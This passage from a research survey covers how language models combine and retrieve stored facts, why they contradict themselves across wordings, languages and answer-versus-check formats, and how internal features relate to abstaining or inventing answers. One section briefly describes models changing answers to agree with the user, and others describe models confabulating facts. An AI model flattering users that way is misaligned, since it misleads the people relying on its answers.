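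Reusing layers may not be enough for a model to combine facts unless its training text includes enough examples of facts being combined. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026) tested a looped model, which runs the same layers more than once. The model didn't generalise to unfamiliar second hops when its training text contained two or four two-hop sentences per single fact. An earlier experiment with shared layers succeeded with 12.6 two-hop sentences per single fact.

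### Memorised facts in the wrong layers

In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) investigated why pretrained models fail to combine facts they have memorized. They fine-tuned six Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models on biomedical and academic facts, at most about 6% of which the models already knew. After training, Qwen2.5-7B recalled 99.6% of the biomedical facts but correctly answered only 12.4% of the two-hop questions about them.

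The researchers then copied the subject's vector from one layer to another within the same question. Unlike back-patching, this could move the vector in either direction. With the best choice of layers, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose to 50.4%, compared with 19.4% when they inserted a vector from an unrelated fact. Copying helped most when the vector came from an early or late layer and was placed in a middle layer. Dai and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning often stores a fact where the model can recall it, but not where the model needs it to answer a two-hop question.

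They also repeated this scan throughout training. Before the model had memorised a fact, moving vectors rarely helped. Once it had, some moves worked, and the range of successful moves widened with more training. Sometimes it widened until the model could answer without help. In other cases the range stopped widening before that point, because the training loss was already near zero and hardly changed the weights any more.

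To keep the process going, they added a term that pulls the subject's vector at half depth towards its vector at three-quarters depth:

loss = usual loss + λ ‖h_mid − h_late‖² / ‖h_late‖²

Training treats h_late as fixed, so it changes only the middle vector. With λ = 1, two-hop accuracy nearly doubled in the two Qwen2.5 models tested and rose by about 20% in the two Llama models, even though training included no two-hop questions.

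The missing link is only part of the reason for the low starting accuracy. When Dai and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B to reason in writing, it answered only 39.0% of the questions correctly, although it could recall nearly all the facts. Some questions were also poor tests of whether a model can combine facts. One asked which drug targets the genes expressed in the embryo, but the only answer accepted was the drug that targets one of those genes.

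### A word to say or an entity to read

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) gives a more specific account of what is wrong with the stored fact, using cases where fine-tuning replaced something the model had already learned. After Qwen2.5-7B learned the false claim that gelato comes from Portugal, it still named Rome as the capital of gelato's country of origin. After it learned that the band the Fireballs came from England, it gave "England" as the name of that country's head of state. According to Shi, fine-tuning stores the new country as a word to output, but looking up that country's capital or head of state requires a vector like the one the model forms when it reads the country's name.

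Shi first looked for the layers in which the second hop uses the bridge entity. For "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart", the method replaces the vector at the end of the phrase with the model's vector for "Denmark" in the sentence "This is about Denmark". The replacement worked best in early-to-middle layers and had little effect in late ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, it raised accuracy from 6% to as much as 20%, compared with 34% when the question named the country. Shi also blocked attention to the phrase from different layers onwards and found that the model used the phrase until about layer 24 of 28.

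The main test used 213 questions from MQuAKE, a benchmark for edited facts. In each question, an edit had changed the bridge entity, and the answer was a fact the model already knew about the new entity. Plain fine-tuning hardly moved the vector for the bridge phrase towards the new entity. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B, this vector was closer to the new entity than to the old one in 23% of questions before the edit and 38% afterwards. When Shi replaced this vector with the original model's vector for the new entity, accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions rose from under 30% to about 54%. This is strong evidence that the fine-tuned model could still perform the second hop when given the right input.

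Shi then added this requirement to the training objective:

loss = usual loss + w (L_read + L_keep)

L_read = ‖h(phrase) − e(new entity)‖² / ‖e(new entity)‖²

h(phrase) is the vector at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart" in the model being trained. The target e(new entity) is the original model's vector for the new country in "This is about …". Both vectors come from the layer where the second hop finishes using the bridge entity. L_keep keeps the vectors for three other people's countries from changing, and w is 3. The training includes no two-hop questions. The table gives accuracy on the 213 questions, and its third row is for CaKE, an editing method that trains on practice questions written by another language model.

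| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, with its own facts | 54% | 51% | 52% | 61% |
| Plain fine-tuning on the edit | 30% | 30% | 30% | 38% |
| Practice questions (CaKE) | 27% | 34% | 31% | 42% |
| Shi's added terms | 71% | 62% | 63% | 78% |

When Shi changed only the target, using the vector that makes the model output the new entity's name, accuracy fell to 22 or 23% in the three smaller models. Shi's method also raised Llama 3's accuracy from 17% to 49% on a version of the test in which Balesni and colleagues had combined invented and real facts, while the objectives they had added themselves left it between 16 and 22%.

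Accuracy was higher on edited facts than on unedited ones, but the two sets of questions may differ in difficulty. The edited question about gelato, for example, ends in a fact about Portugal, and the original in a fact about Italy. Under a stricter scoring rule, which rejected answers that mentioned the bridge entity or the old answer, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell to 50% on edited facts and 35% on unedited ones. Shi also retrained the same model on true facts it had already learned and asked new kinds of two-hop questions about them. Accuracy rose from 75% to 89%, whereas plain fine-tuning on the same text lowered it to 57%. This suggests that facts from pretraining can have the same defect.

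The results come from a single author and from models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In most of the tests, each edit also had its own set of added weights. When one set had to hold all 213 of the true facts, the improvement was smaller, from 75% to 81%. After an edit, Qwen2.5-7B still correctly answered only 66% of the questions it had previously got right about other subjects of the same relation, although plain fine-tuning preserved even fewer (42%).

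Shi's results also conflict with those of Dai and colleagues, whose added term nearly doubled two-hop accuracy in Qwen2.5 models. When Shi applied the same term to edited facts, Qwen2.5-7B scored 23%, lower than with plain fine-tuning. This may be because Dai's models learned facts that were almost entirely new to them, whereas in Shi's tests an old fact competed with the new one. Copying the model's own late-layer vector doesn't necessarily remove the old fact.

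### What newer models can combine

Leading models have become much better at combining facts they learned in pretraining. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked models questions such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year given by 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. They had to answer without writing out any steps. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored below 5%.

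| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

The results for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts with the numbers 1 to 300 after the question. Like the repeated "Let me think." in the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, these numbers give the model extra computation. Without them, Opus 4 scored 17% on the two-hop questions and Gemini 3 Pro scored 46%. Gemini's score is less certain than the others because its developer doesn't let users switch thinking off. Greenblatt used a workaround and counted any answer with visible thinking as wrong, but some thinking may have stayed hidden.

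A later post, *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do roughly four to five hops, even when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two to three for GPT-5.6 Sol. It favours looping as an explanation. Much as in back-patching, a looped model could return to the early layers that hold the next fact, and it could carry back a whole vector instead of a single word.

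Open models still often fail to combine facts they know. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron with thinking switched off, using only facts that the models knew. They correctly answered 37 to 64% of two-hop questions and at most 12% of questions with four or more hops. The three models in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), each with 1 to 2 billion parameters, knew nearly all the individual facts but combined only 11 or 12 of 20 pairs. A common error in small models is to stop at the bridge entity. For instance, a model asked for the capital of Hamlet's country might answer "Denmark".

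Much of the difficulty comes from retrieving facts from the weights. When *ImplicitHop* put the facts in the prompt under invented names, the same three open models answered at least 94% of questions with up to three hops. But some models also fail when the facts are in the prompt, and storage can't explain those errors. A November 2026 part of *Physics of Language Models* gave models three people's birth years, three statements that someone was born in the same year as one of them, and a question about a birth year. Models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, couldn't reliably beat the 33% expected from guessing, although they answered the one-hop version almost perfectly.

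None of these tests of leading models involved teaching them new facts, so they don't show whether the gap Shi found after fine-tuning has closed. That gap was still 23 percentage points in Shi's largest model (38% against 61%). A developer who fine-tunes a model on a new fact and checks only that it can state that fact could therefore release a model that names the new country when asked directly but still gives the old country's head of state.

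## Contradictory answers across wordings, languages and question formats

A model can contradict itself even about a single fact. BERT-large, an early language model that fills in missing words, completed "iCloud is developed by" with Microsoft, "iCloud, created by" with Google and "iCloud was created by" with Sony. The right answer is Apple. Each wording gives the model a different vector, which can retrieve a different mix of associations. BERT-large presumably associated iCloud with several technology companies, so it would be misleading to ask which one it believed had made iCloud.

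A small difference in wording can change a model's answer. Suppose everything a model retrieves about Oasis favours the Boardwalk, the correct venue for the band's first gig, over another Manchester club by 0.5 in the scores that determine a token's probability. If the word "debut" favours the other club by 0.8, because it often appears near that club's name, the model will answer correctly when asked about the band's first gig but wrongly when asked about its debut. As with a statement and its negation, next-token training doesn't require the two answers to agree.

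### Agreement across paraphrases

The iCloud example comes from *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021), the first large measurement of this problem. The researchers collected 328 sentence templates for 38 relations, such as "Seinfeld originally aired on" and "Seinfeld premiered on". For the 31 relations with only one right object, they compared every pair of templates and counted how often a model gave the same object, whether right or wrong.

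BERT-large had the highest agreement, at 61.1%. It named the right object for 48.1% of facts with a standard template, but for only 29.5% with every template. Agreement ranged from 92% for capitals to 44% for owners. It was 65.2% for facts that the model got right with at least one template and 48.1% for the others, so the model often contradicted itself even about facts it could recall. The test was easier than an ordinary question, because the model could choose only from a list of possible objects.

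Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, repeated the exercise with 13 newer models and full questions. They had GPT-4.1-mini reword questions from two factual tests and two mathematical ones, and discarded rewordings that were too similar to the original or failed either of two automatic checks that the meaning was unchanged. They graded each answer as right or wrong, and the factual tests had a third grade for questions not attempted. The last column below gives the share of questions whose grade changed with the wording.

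| Model and test | Right, original wording | Right, most common grade | Grades differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% | 38.4% | 29.7% |
| Qwen3 32B, SimpleQA | 4.2% | 3.5% | 35.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, SimpleQA | 1.1% | 0.6% | 47.2% |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.0% | 93.6% | 15.1% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed because gains and losses cancelled out, which may also have happened when WikiProfile showed no effect of phrasing.

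However, the last column does not measure how often a model stores a fact but fails to retrieve it under some wordings. Qwen3 1.7B almost never answered correctly, so nearly all its changes of grade must have been between a wrong answer and no answer. The grades also do not show contradictions between two different wrong answers, since both get the same grade.

The mathematics problems contain the facts needed to solve them, yet GPT-4.1's grades differed across wordings for 15.1% of them, so recall doesn't explain all of the sensitivity to wording. Some of it may come from flawed rewordings. On GSM8K, 12 of the 13 models lost between 4.3 and 6.4 percentage points on average across the wordings, and strong models lost about as much as weak ones. That could happen if a few rewordings had dropped a detail, or if the models had seen the original problems in training. Human annotators agreed that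 the question was unchanged in 92 to 98% of cases. If each of five rewordings had a 5% chance of changing the question, 23% of questions would have at least one flawed version. Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checks did not change their conclusions.

Larger Qwen3 models changed their answers less often than smaller ones, and thinking helped too, but neither removed the problem.

### Confabulation and semantic illusion

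In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (October 2026), Kim, Gal and colleagues proposed using rewording to sort errors by cause. When a model answers a question wrongly, they try paraphrases, different instructions and different sampling settings, none of which add information. If any of these produces the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion. If none does, and the model never expresses doubt, they call it a confabulation and conclude that the fact is probably absent from the model or inaccessible.

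The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's.

Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on factual questions from SimpleQA and TriviaQA, a trivia test. With ten paraphrases per question, the questions that the models first failed to answer correctly divided as follows:

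| | Instructions ask only for an answer | One instruction invites "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% |
| Confabulation | 36% | 4% |
| Expressed uncertainty, never right | 2% | 32% |

Most of the errors were therefore semantic illusions, which suggests that the models had stored many of the facts they got wrong. But a single right answer is enough for an error to count as a semantic illusion, and right answers were rare. In the median case, Gemma answered 17% of 30 paraphrases correctly and Llama 13%. Some of these right answers could be lucky guesses. A model that picked at random among 20 plausible answers would have a 40% chance of being right at least once in ten independent attempts, and a 79% chance in 30.

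Kim and colleagues point out that the share of confabulations is an upper limit, because further paraphrases can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but not the reverse. The share of semantic illusions therefore grows with the number of attempts and may overstate how many facts the models had stored. The fall in confabulations from 36% to 4% also calls for caution, because a single "I don't know" moves a question out of that category.

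The distinction helps predict which errors are easy to correct. Seven methods that rely on estimates of a model's uncertainty corrected 29.5% of the semantic illusions they flagged, but only 3.9% of the confabulations. Methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations. Part of the difference between semantic illusions and confabulations follows from their definitions, since almost any change to the process is more likely to produce a right answer if the model already gives one sometimes. However, the methods received only the original wording, so they couldn't reuse a paraphrase that had worked.

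### One fact in several languages

A translated question differs from the original more than a paraphrase does. A model may have learned a fact from Hindi text and stored it in a way that only a Hindi question can retrieve. Or it may have a single store for all languages but fail to express the answer in the language of the question.

*Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) found evidence of a store of facts shared across languages in two older models, Llama 2 7B and BLOOM-560M. The study tested 2,619 facts in 12 languages for Llama 2 and seven for BLOOM. When asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, Llama 2 answered "Toronto". The logit lens showed the English word "Ottawa" in the middle layers, before the Chinese word for Toronto overtook it near the end. On average, wrong answers followed the same pattern. The models' vectors for the same question in English and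 another language were also most alike in the middle layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the vectors point in the same direction).

The researchers then replaced the last layers with a linear map, fitted for each language using facts the model already got right. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% in Llama 2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM. This removed only about 15% of each model's errors, so the final step into the target language probably isn't the main cause of most of them.

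Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, reached a similar estimate for Llama-3.2-3B, which they tested in English and five other languages. In 21.7% of its errors, the right answer appeared in English at around layer 21 but never in the language of the question. In the other 78.3%, the right answer didn't appear in English either. Some of these errors may involve facts that the model couldn't recall even when asked in English.

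To test whether these failures were reversible, Lu and colleagues added two vectors to the model's activations. The first was the average difference between the activations for translation prompts and those for factual questions. With this vector, the model correctly converted 67.7% of its right English answers, up from 39.6%. The second was an average over prompts that began with five worked examples, and it made the right English answer appear more often. Together, the two vectors raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on average. An average over many facts can't supply the answer to one question, so the model must have stored many of the facts it had failed to recall. However, some of the gain may have come from showing the model what kind of answer to give.

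In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested larger models: two Gemini 2.5 models, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-R1. Some of the questions were about Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of 12 languages. The researchers sampled ten answers per language, converted them into vectors, and compared the average for the article's language with the average for the others. The averages moved steadily closer as more answers were included, which should not happen if the models stored each language's knowledge separately. For about 90% of questions, the averages ended up as close as correct answers in different languages normally are. On a multiple-choice test that mixed languages within a question, the figure was 95%.

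Piratla and colleagues conclude that models usually prefer the same answer in every language but prefer it less strongly in some. Suppose the right answer's logit is 2 higher than that of its only competitor in the original language. Its probability is then e²/(e² + 1), or 88%. If the difference falls to 1 in another language, the probability is 73%, and the model gives the wrong answer in more than a quarter of samples. In a set of ten samples, more than half would still be right about 90% of the time.

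This is evidence against separate stores, but not against a failure of retrieval, because weak retrieval would also reduce the lead. The measure is also lenient, because two wrong names of the same kind can have similar vectors, and guesses at a year can average close to the right year even if the model has never stored it.

In another experiment, the researchers translated the questions but kept names in the spelling of the original language, which closed 60 to 70% of the gap in Gemini 2.0 models. This suggests that the models had difficulty connecting a name in another script with what they had stored about it. Never having seen the name in that script doesn't fully explain the difficulty. The models answered a question about Pavagadh, an Indian pilgrimage site, correctly in almost every language, although the name appears on the web only in Hindi, English and Korean.

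### Answering, checking and negating

Models can also contradict themselves when they check their own answers. In September 2023, ChatGPT correctly answered that 7 + 8 is 15 but replied "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, measured how common this was. For factual questions, they asked a model to write one correct and one misleading answer, then showed it both in random order and asked which was correct. They did this because a model that always says yes would get a perfect score if asked only whether its answer was right.

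On factual questions, GPT-4 chose the answer it had labeled correct 95.3% of the time. Its average over five tasks was 75.8%, because it did much worse on arithmetic and on tasks with conflicting instructions, where guessing would score 50%. GPT-4 therefore contradicted itself least where it relied most on stored facts. The factual test may have been easier, though, because the model could generate a misleading answer that was obviously wrong.

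Later research measures the mismatch over many possible answers. *RankAlign* (2025) compares how strongly a model favours each answer when generating with how strongly it favours the same answer when checking. The two should not match exactly, because the probability of generating an answer depends on how common it is as well as on whether it is correct, as *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) points out. A model may rarely write that a poodle is a mammal, because people usually call it a dog, and still correctly accept the statement without contradicting itself. It would contradict itself if it asserted an answer and then rejected it.

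On hard questions, models' ability to check answers seems to grow faster than their ability to produce them. *UQ* (2025) reports this for models checking answers written by other models, although the trend was noisier when more models were included. This fits the finding that models could often recognise the answer to a reversed question even when they failed to produce it.

A model's answers can also change with the length of the query. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) compares short questions with long queries that ask for several facts. In the long answers, accuracy fell from 51% for early facts to 30% for later ones. When a model's short and long answers matched, it tended to use more similar internal components to produce them. A measure of this similarity predicted with 78% accuracy whether the two answers would match.

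Errors with negation are harder to connect with storage. The pretrained models that Richardson and colleagues tested did badly on both negation and the rule that an object can't be in two places at once. Llama-2 judged an albatross both to be and not to be an organism. One possible explanation is that some attention heads make a subject's attributes more likely in the output whatever the rest of the sentence says. The word "not" would then have to counteract the effect of "albatross". No experiment described here tests this, and models also violate the negation condition when judging texts in the prompt, so storage can be at most part of the cause.

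### Random sampling and deference to the user

Random sampling explains some contradictions, but not those that Faghih and colleagues found, because they used deterministic decoding, which removes random choice. Piratla and colleagues note that commercial models' answers can still vary slightly under deterministic decoding, partly because of rounding errors in the hardware. Removing randomness can also make a model repeat the same wrong answer. The Indian organisation Kreeda Bharti was founded in 1992. When asked for the year, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave answers averaging 1991.7 with normal sampling, but always answered 1986 with sampling switched off.

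Models may also change their answers to agree with the user, which could add contradictions in newer models. This can't explain why BERT-large contradicted itself, since its training included no human feedback and the templates contained no opinions. In their survey, Song and colleagues trace the effects of framing and order to human biases in the training text and to the way a transformer reads from left to right, and report that training on human feedback can amplify them.

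*ConsistencyAI* (2025) compares the facts that models give to users from different demographic groups. Grok-4, Grok-3 and GPT-5 were the most consistent, but newer and larger models weren't reliably more consistent. A model can adapt its choice of facts to a user without agreeing with anything the user has said, so this comparison doesn't directly test deference.

### Training for consistency

Elazar and colleagues tried to train BERT-base to agree with itself. They added a term that penalises differences between the probabilities Q that the model gives to possible objects after two wordings, n and m:

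loss = usual loss + λ Σ [KL(Qₙ‖Qₘ) + KL(Qₘ‖Qₙ)]

The sum covers all pairs of wordings, and KL is the divergence that Guo and Li used to measure memory. The researchers trained on three relations and tested on 25 others.

| | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original BERT-base | 58.2% | 45.6% |
| Trained with both terms | 64.0% | 47.4% |
| Trained with the usual term only | 60.9% | 46.9% |
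| Trained with the consistency term only | 80.8% | 16.9% |
| Always giving the relation's most common object | 100% | 24.4% |

The consistency term rewards consistent answers whether they are right or wrong, so training with it alone made the model's answers much more consistent but much less accurate. Combining it with ordinary training helped slightly.

Li and colleagues got a larger improvement by selecting the training data. They had Alpaca-30B, a 2023 model, answer questions and check its answers, then fine-tuned it only on the cases where the answer and the check agreed. Repeating this process raised consistency from 60% to 93%. Answer quality improved by 16% and the accuracy of the checks by 6.3%, although the researchers never supplied correct answers. This can work if answering and checking tend to fail on different questions, because an answer that passes the check is then more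 likely to be right.

Training can also improve consistency between languages. *PolyFact* (2026) describes a model that retrieved "London" but failed to produce the Spanish "Londres". After reinforcement learning aimed at consistency, the Spanish form overtook the English one in the later layers.

Other systems enforce consistency from outside the model. Cheng and colleagues describe BeliefBank, which stores a model's answers and uses a solver to reverse those that conflict with the rest. Suppose the stored answers are that a magpie is a bird, that birds have wings, and that magpies do not have wings. Reversing any one of the three would resolve the conflict, so the solver can choose well only if the model's confidence in each answer indicates how likely that answer is to be correct.

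Faghih and colleagues had models paraphrase each question before answering it. This increased the share of right answers on SimpleQA for six of seven models. They describe this as recovering latent knowledge. But for GPT-3.5, right answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% while wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, because the model abstained much less. For GPT-4.1, right answers rose from 39.4% to 41.8% and wrong answers stayed at about 50%.

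A simpler way to make a model consistent is to give every wording of a question the model's most common answer. The earlier table suggests that this would do little for accuracy, since using GPT-4.1's most common grade changed its SimpleQA score from 38.3% to 38.4%. For most semantic illusions, it could lower accuracy. In the median case, the two models that Kim and colleagues tested gave the right answer for fewer than one in five paraphrases, so the most common answer would usually be wrong and would replace the few right ones.

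## Whether the model registers that it does not know

A model whose answers change with the wording of a question would often do better to abstain. Asking every question several times would expose the disagreement, but it would be cheaper if the model's activations showed, before it answered, that it lacked the fact. Researchers have proposed that chat models contain a kind of gate. By default they tend to decline, and features that respond to familiar names suppress this tendency. (A feature is a direction in the activations that corresponds to a recognisable concept.)

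Such a gate would fail when the name is familiar but the fact is missing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's tendency to decline is 3 − 4F, where F is the familiarity of the name from 0 to 1, and that the model answers whenever the result is below zero. For a band that doesn't exist, with F = 0.1, the result is 2.6, so the model declines. For Oasis, with F = 0.9, the result is −0.6, so the model answers. Because F depends only on the name, the model answers every question about Oasis, including one about a venue it never stored.

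### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features of this kind in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, an open Google model. They had the base models complete statements about basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest.

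To find the features, they used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Each direction dᵢ is a feature, and aᵢ is its activation, which is zero for most features on any given input. At the last token of each name, the researchers computed for every feature

separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

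They found each feature's lowest separation across the four types of name, then chose the feature for which this value was highest. This favours features that respond to familiarity in general over those that respond to, say, famous athletes. They chose an unknown-entity feature in the same way, with the two shares swapped. The best features were in the middle layers. In the smaller model, the known-entity feature is active for Michael Jordan and *12 Angry Men*, and the unknown-entity feature is active for "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

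The researchers then steered the chat version of Gemma with these features while asking it 100 questions about unknown names. They added the chosen feature's direction, scaled to about twice the length of the activation vector, at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message. With the unknown-entity feature, the smaller model abstained on almost every question. The same steering made it decline to answer about a famous basketball player. The known-entity feature reduced abstention slightly and led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player. When the researchers changed the weights so that no part of the model could write along the unknown-entity direction, abstentions fell sharply. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

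The autoencoders were trained on the base model, which hadn't yet learned to abstain. Fine-tuning may therefore have taught the chat model to abstain by building on a distinction already learned in pretraining.

The features also affected the lookup of facts. As in the older models that Geva and colleagues studied, attention heads in Gemma's upper layers copy attributes from the name to the end of the prompt. Steering with the unknown-entity feature made these heads attend less to the name, even a known one, and steering with the known-entity feature made them attend more. The unknown-entity feature could thus both make the model more likely to decline and reduce its access to the facts it would need to answer.

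Besides familiarity, Ferrando and colleagues looked for other signs of error. Among questions that the chat models answered, they found features whose activation differed between right and wrong answers. In a small Gemma chat model, the best of these, measured just before the answer began, was more active for a wrong answer than for a right one 73% of the time (50% would be chance). In ordinary text, this feature responds to undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation.

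### A default tendency to decline

Experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, suggest how features for familiar names could control whether the model answers. Researchers traced which features contributed to an output token, then tested these links by strengthening or suppressing the features. One test used Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to the model. Given an unfinished sentence about the sport he plays, the model completed it with "pickleball". When a user instead asked which sport he plays, the model produced an apology and a statement that it could find no record of him.

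A group of "can't answer" features led to the apology. Features that respond to almost any user message activated this group, so declining appears to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names activated the group further. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppressed the group, and the model answered "Basketball". Strengthening the known-answer features for the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. Suppressing them for the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical".

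The gate may also explain an invented answer. When a user asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy didn't write. Several known-entity and known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline. For Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, none of the known-answer features was active, and the model declined without intervention.

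The Karpathy example fits the proposal well, but a single case can't show how many hallucinations arise this way. Contrary to one prediction, activating the unfamiliar-name features didn't make the model decline to answer about Jordan. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' activations on the original prompts to have interesting effects. The Gemma experiments have the same weakness.

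### The audit at ordinary values

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested whether the two published features of Gemma 2 2B affect abstention at the values they normally take. They first repeated the original steering on 400 questions about unknown names, and abstention rose from 33.0% to 79.0%. They then set the unknown-entity feature to fixed values, at the last token of the name only, in 400 new questions:

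| Value of the unknown-entity feature | Abstention |
|---|---|
| Unedited (median 4.8, highest 31.7) | 37.0% |
| 15.5, near the top of its normal range | 38.5% |
| 117.8, the value that the published steering reaches | 49.0% |

The feature had a clear effect only when set to almost four times the highest value it reached without intervention. Even then, the effect was smaller than with the original steering, probably because the original steering also changed the tokens after the name.

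A stricter test swaps values between real questions. Che and Li paired each question about a known name (c₀) with a question of the same type about an unknown one (c₁). Let Z₀ and Z₁ be the feature's natural values on the two questions, and Y(c, z) be 1 if the model abstains on question c with the feature set to z, and 0 if it doesn't. With E for the average over all pairs, the natural difference in abstention is

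Δ = E[Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)]

Installation copies the unknown name's value into the question about the known name, and measures how much of the difference appears:

ρ_install = E[Y(c₀, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)] / Δ

Removal copies the known name's value into the question about the unknown name, and measures how much of the difference disappears:

ρ_remove = E[Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₁, Z₀)] / Δ

The third test, rescue, starts with an edit in an earlier layer that reduces abstention on unknown names. While that edit stays in place, the researchers restore the feature to its natural value in a later layer. If Y_U is the outcome with the edit alone and Y_UR the outcome after restoration, then

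ρ_rescue = E[Y_UR − Y_U] / E[Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y_U]

As in other patching experiments, installing the feature's ordinary value tests whether that value is enough to produce the behavior, and removing and then restoring it tests whether the model depends on the feature.

Across 148 pairs, Gemma abstained on 45 questions about known names and 86 about unknown ones, a difference of 41. Installing the unknown-entity feature on the known-name questions raised abstentions from 45 to 50, which is 12% of that difference. Removing it on the unknown-name questions lowered abstentions from 86 to 83, or 7% of the difference. The table also gives results for the known-entity feature and three comparisons.

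| What the researchers edited | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 7% | not run |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 5% | 20% | not run |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% | 9% |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% | 26% |
| 147 grammar features, Pythia 70M | 95% | 95% | 88% |

The grammar features help a very small model choose between "is" and "are", and their high scores show that the tests can confirm a mechanism when one is present. For the two published features, none of the four effects was statistically different from zero. But the margin of error is wide with 148 pairs. For example, the 95% interval for the effect of removing the known-entity feature runs from 0 to 39%.

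Another experiment used 500 pairs of names, each pair a common and a rare name for the same thing, such as the game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation BFP4F. Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher when the question used the common name. Copying the entire activation vector from the common name to the rare one recovered 10.6 of those points, while copying only the known-entity feature recovered none.

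The known–unknown directions are simpler than the published features, since each is the difference between the average activations for unknown and known names. In Llama, setting the activation along this direction to its usual value for unknown names raised abstention on known names from 120 to 280 out of 400, close to the 299 for unknown names. Removing the direction lowered abstention on unknown names only from 299 to 287. The value is therefore almost enough to make Llama abstain as often as it does on unknown names, but other tokens or layers apparently carry the same information, so Llama still abstains without it. In Gemma, removing the direction had a large effect and setting its value had a small one.

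These results support the idea that information about familiarity influences whether a model abstains, but they don't support treating the two published features as the mechanism that controls abstention. They also don't test the features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which would need a similar audit.

### Detection without control

A model's activations can clearly show that a name is unfamiliar even when the model answers anyway. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2 2B about 50 invented things, including the capital of Norlandia, and 50 real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated the two sets without error. Yet when asked 100 questions about invented things, the model made up answers to about 70% of them.

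To explain this, the researchers used the model's output weights to build two directions, a detecting direction that identifies invented entities and a controlling direction that makes the model decline to answer. The detecting direction favours words that open a cautious reply, such as "Unfortunately", over words that open a confident one, such as "The". The controlling direction favours words such as "cannot". The two directions were only slightly aligned, with a cosine of 0.12 (about 83 degrees), compared with about 0.02 for typical unrelated vectors with this many dimensions. A second detecting direction, calculated from the model's activations, had a cosine of −0.06 with the controlling direction, and adding this second direction made the model decline less often.

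The cosine itself explains little, and Galeone and colleagues conclude that it can't predict whether a direction will steer a model. The two detecting directions both separated real from invented entities almost perfectly, but the cosine between them was only 0.11. In Llama 3.2 1B, the cosine between the detection and control directions was 0.20, and that model declined every question about an invented entity. Detecting directions can also change behaviour, since adding the one built from output words cut invented answers from about 70% to 40%.

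As a partial fix, they rotated this detecting direction towards the controlling one:

d(θ) = cos θ · d_detect + sin θ · d_control

Here d_control is the part of the controlling direction that is perpendicular to d_detect. At 15 degrees, the mixture is 0.97 of the first and 0.26 of the second. They tested it on 115 new questions:

| Questions | Declined, no steering | Declined, rotated direction |
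|---|---|---|
| 30 with obviously invented names | 40% | 73% |
| 30 with plausible inventions, such as the Treaty of Valmora | 13% | 60% |
| 55 about real things | 0% | 2% (one question) |

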